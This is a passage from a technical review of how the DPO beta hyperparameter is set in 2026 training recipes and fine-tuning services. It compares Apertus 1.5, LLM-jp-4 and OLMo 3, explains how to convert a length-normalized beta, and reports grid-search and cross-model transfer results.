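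Reported scores for plain DPO also differ between papers. For DPO on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-Instruct model, Wu and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 21.0% on AlpacaEval 2, while the epsilon-DPO comparison uses the SimPO paper's figure of 26.8%. Beta-DPO's gain over DPO on that model was 2.6 points, less than half the 5.8-point gap between the two baseline figures.

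## Beta in published training recipes and fine-tuning services

Model developers publish widely different values of beta. In the technical report *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the Swiss AI Initiative gives a beta of 25 for one stage of training its 70-billion-parameter model and 0.1 for the next. The penalties differ less than the beta values do, because the first stage divides log-probabilities by answer length.

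### Two recipes from October 2026

The table lists the DPO stages of Apertus 1.5 and of LLM-jp-4, a Japanese family of open models described in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). In the online stages, the model writes 8 or 12 new answers to each prompt, a language-model judge scores them, and the best and worst answers become the training pair.

| Model and stage | Log-probabilities | Beta | Peak learning rate (millionths) | Passes through the data | Basis for beta |
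|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4, 8B and 32B, fixed pairs (October 2026) | Summed | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | No reason given |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, fixed pairs (October 2026) | Divided by length | 25 | 1 | 1 | Grid search on an earlier 8B model |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, online (October 2026) | Presumably summed | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | Held fixed while the learning rate varied |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, online (October 2026) | Presumably summed | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1 | Same value as the 8B model |

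Neither recipe adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss. Shi and colleagues name Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron as models whose developers did add one, so those recipes rely less on beta to limit drift.

Outside researchers have published DPO settings for OLMo 3, an open model family from November 2025. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists a beta of 5, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and one pass through the data, and *WildTrace* (2026) used the same values in its own DPO run on the 7-billion-parameter version. *GAW-PO* (2026) followed the OLMo 3 recipe for batch size and learning-rate schedule but set beta to 0.1.

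### Converting a length-normalized beta

Length-normalized DPO divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens, so the loss depends on

beta × (log-ratio of W / length of W − log-ratio of L / length of L).

If both answers have 200 tokens, length normalization is equivalent to dividing beta by 200. A length-normalized beta of 25 then acts like an ordinary beta of 0.125, close to the 0.1 that the Apertus team used online, and a length-normalized beta of 5 acts like 0.025.

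The conversion depends on answer length. At a length-normalized beta of 25, a model reaches 95% confidence in a label at a margin of 0.12 nats per token, which is 6 nats for a 50-token answer, 24 nats for 200 tokens and 120 nats for 1,000 tokens. Beta therefore controls drift per token under length normalization, rather than drift per answer as in ordinary DPO.

LLM-jp-4 was trained on sequences of up to 64,000 tokens, so the difference between ordinary and length-normalized beta is large. For a 2,000-token answer, its ordinary beta of 0.5 corresponds to a length-normalized beta of 1,000, forty times the Apertus value.

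A length-normalized beta has no single ordinary equivalent when the two answers differ in length. For example, a length-normalized beta of 25 corresponds to an ordinary beta of 0.0625 for a preferred answer of 400 tokens and 0.25 for a rejected answer of 100 tokens. A change of 1 nat in the rejected answer's log-probability then counts four times as much as the same change in the preferred answer's. The derivation of DPO also no longer holds, because beta × log Z differs between the two answers and does not cancel.

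Developers who copy a beta from another recipe therefore also need to match its choice of summed or length-normalized log-probabilities. For a 200-token answer, a beta of 5 on summed log-probabilities is a penalty 200 times as strong as a beta of 5 with length normalization. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used summed log-probabilities for a small Llama model and length normalization with a beta of 5 for OLMo 2.

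### How the learning rate changes the best beta

The Apertus team published the grid search they used to choose a beta of 25. They trained the supervised fine-tuned version of their previous 8-billion-parameter model with length-normalized DPO on fixed pairs, then averaged each run's scores on 16 benchmarks. The table gives the gain over the starting model in percentage points, with "None" for runs that did not improve.

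| Length-normalized beta | Ordinary beta for 200-token answers | Learning rate 0.1 millionths | Learning rate 0.5 millionths | Learning rate 1 millionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | +1.6 | None | None |
| 2.5 | 0.0125 | +3.2 | None | None |
| 5 | 0.025 | +4.1 | +2.5 | None |
| 25 | 0.125 | +3.5 | +5.1 | +5.5 |
| 50 | 0.25 | +2.6 | +3.8 | +4.4 |
| 100 | 0.5 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +3.2 |

The best beta depends on the learning rate and is lower at the lowest learning rate. A small learning rate limits drift by itself, so the model needs a smaller penalty. A beta of 5 worked best at a learning rate of 1e-7 but gave no benefit at 1e-6. OLMo 3 reportedly used a beta of 5 with a learning rate of 1e-6, so if it also normalized by length, its settings would have given no benefit on the Apertus model and data.

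As in the controlled sweeps, results in the grid were worse on both sides of the best beta. But the Apertus team did not report KL for these runs, so the failures at small betas could come from overoptimization or from unstable training. Individual benchmark scores suggest that the models changed a great deal. At a beta of 5 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the AlpacaEval score rose from 5.1 to 44.1, the highest among the ten best runs of the original grid. Accuracy fell from 54.1% to 32.5% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and from 36.0% to 29.8% on MBPP, a programming test, though the average still rose by 2.5 points.

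With ordinary DPO, the team tried 60 combinations of beta, learning rate and batch size. The ten best runs had average scores within about half a point of one another, and all used a beta of 0.1 or less. The top run, with a beta of 0.05, gained 4.1 points on average, but its score on ToxiGen, a safety benchmark, dropped from 78.5 to 64.4. A beta chosen by average score is the best compromise across the benchmarks the developers happened to include, but the model can still get worse on some of them.

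The 8B model's online settings did not work well on the larger model. When the team applied them to an earlier 70B model, the average score rose from 46.3 to 47.6, but answers shrank from 280 to 160 tokens, coding fell from 60.5 to 44.3, and mathematics fell from 27.2 to 20.7. A lower learning rate with a beta of 0.25 or 0.35 avoided these declines and raised the average to about 49. For the final 70B model, the team first ran DPO on fixed pairs, which restored longer answers, and then returned to online training with a beta of 0.1 and half the 8B model's learning rate.

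Stopping early has a similar effect to lowering the learning rate. Shi and colleagues used peak learning rates of 5×10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵ and decided when to stop based on regular quality checks. Quality can start to fall during the first pass through the data, so a beta that works with such checks may be too small for a developer who always trains to the end. A proper comparison of recipes would require the final KL, which neither LLM-jp nor the Apertus team reports for its DPO training. For the 70B runs, the Apertus tables give answer length and the share of degenerate outputs, which can reveal damage that an average score can miss.

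### Reusing another model's settings

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether settings transfer. They trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, at many combinations of beta and learning rate, and evaluated them on four chat benchmarks and seven tests with fixed answers.

At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings differed by 295 Elo points, so the best model would win about 85% of comparisons with the worst. DPO scored 176 points above the supervised fine-tuned model. If the best setting produced that gain, the worst model was 119 points below the supervised fine-tuned model and would win only about a third of comparisons with it.

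On one preference dataset, a beta of 0.01 gave the best overall results for every model size. This was the smallest value tried, so the optimum may be lower. When Mahadik and colleagues repeated the shared grid of nine settings on a second dataset, the best setting from the first dataset remained the best for the smallest model but was the worst of the nine for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models.

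Small models were also poor predictors of which settings worked best for large ones. Rankings of settings on the chat benchmarks were similar between the two smallest models and among the three largest, but negatively correlated across the two groups. On average, the run with the lowest validation loss performed about halfway between the best and worst settings.

A more reliable shortcut was to start training the target model itself and evaluate it early. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size. Mahadik and colleagues recommend using these partial runs to narrow the choice of settings, searching beta and the learning rate together, and extending the search range if the best value is at its edge. They trained each setting with only one random seed and did not plot quality against KL, so their grid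 can be used to find good settings but not to determine why the bad ones failed.

### Defaults in libraries and services

Many users start from a beta of 0.1. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) calls this the "standard default" and traces it to the original DPO work. It warns that smaller values risk overoptimization and argues that larger ones would constrain the model too much, because the two answers in each of the paper's preference pairs are very similar. This advice fits the theory, but the original DPO experiments did little to test the value of 0.1.

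The default of 0.1 has also spread to losses where the parameter has a different role. *GAW-PO* set tau to 0.1 in its IPO baseline to match DPO's beta, explaining that the IPO paper gives no recipe for language models. But tau sets a target margin in IPO, while beta sets no such target in DPO for pairs with a unanimous label.

TRL, a widely used open-source library for this kind of training, ties its recommended learning rate to beta for KTO, a related method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. At a beta of 0.1, it recommends a learning rate of at most one millionth. *GAW-PO* followed this limit because higher rates degrade training.

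OpenAI's DPO fine-tuning service lets customers set beta. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used the service to train GPT-4.1 mini at betas of 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. Customers set the learning rate as a multiplier on a base rate, which makes these betas hard to compare with those in open recipes. The paper also reports the reciprocal of the service's beta, so that larger numbers mean stronger pressure from the preferences.

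In these runs, the preferred answer expressed the target view in all 438 pairs, and the model saw each pair three times. When the labels are this one-sided, beta mainly sets how fast the model drifts, so the number of passes also matters.

### DPO beside reinforcement learning in 2026

In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert asks why DPO comes up so rarely in discussions of the strongest models. He thinks most large developers have the engineering resources to use methods with higher peak performance, and he describes DPO as a path to a solid model but not the best one. He expects it to help most in recipes like OLMo 3's, which combine training data from many different teacher models. Lambert worked on OLMo 3, but he presents these views as hypotheses, not measured results.

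DPO remains common in open models, often as one stage among several. Lambert lists SmolLM3 and OLMo 3, both trained with DPO after supervised fine-tuning, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, trained with DPO combined with a second loss. Liquid AI used length-normalized DPO for LFM2 before a final stage of reinforcement learning. More recently, LLM-jp-4 went straight from supervised fine-tuning to DPO, and *Limite 1B* (November 2026) describes a DPO stage followed by three runs of reinforcement learning.

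The Apertus team compared DPO with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the results on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions such as a word limit.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | IFEval score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 80.2 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 80.0 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 85.8 |
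| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 |

Online DPO did as well as reinforcement learning on this test, although its judge never automatically checked whether answers followed the instructions. Combining the two methods did better than either alone. DPO on fixed pairs gave no improvement. In online DPO, a judge scores new answers throughout training, which also supplies the outside score that ordinary DPO lacks.
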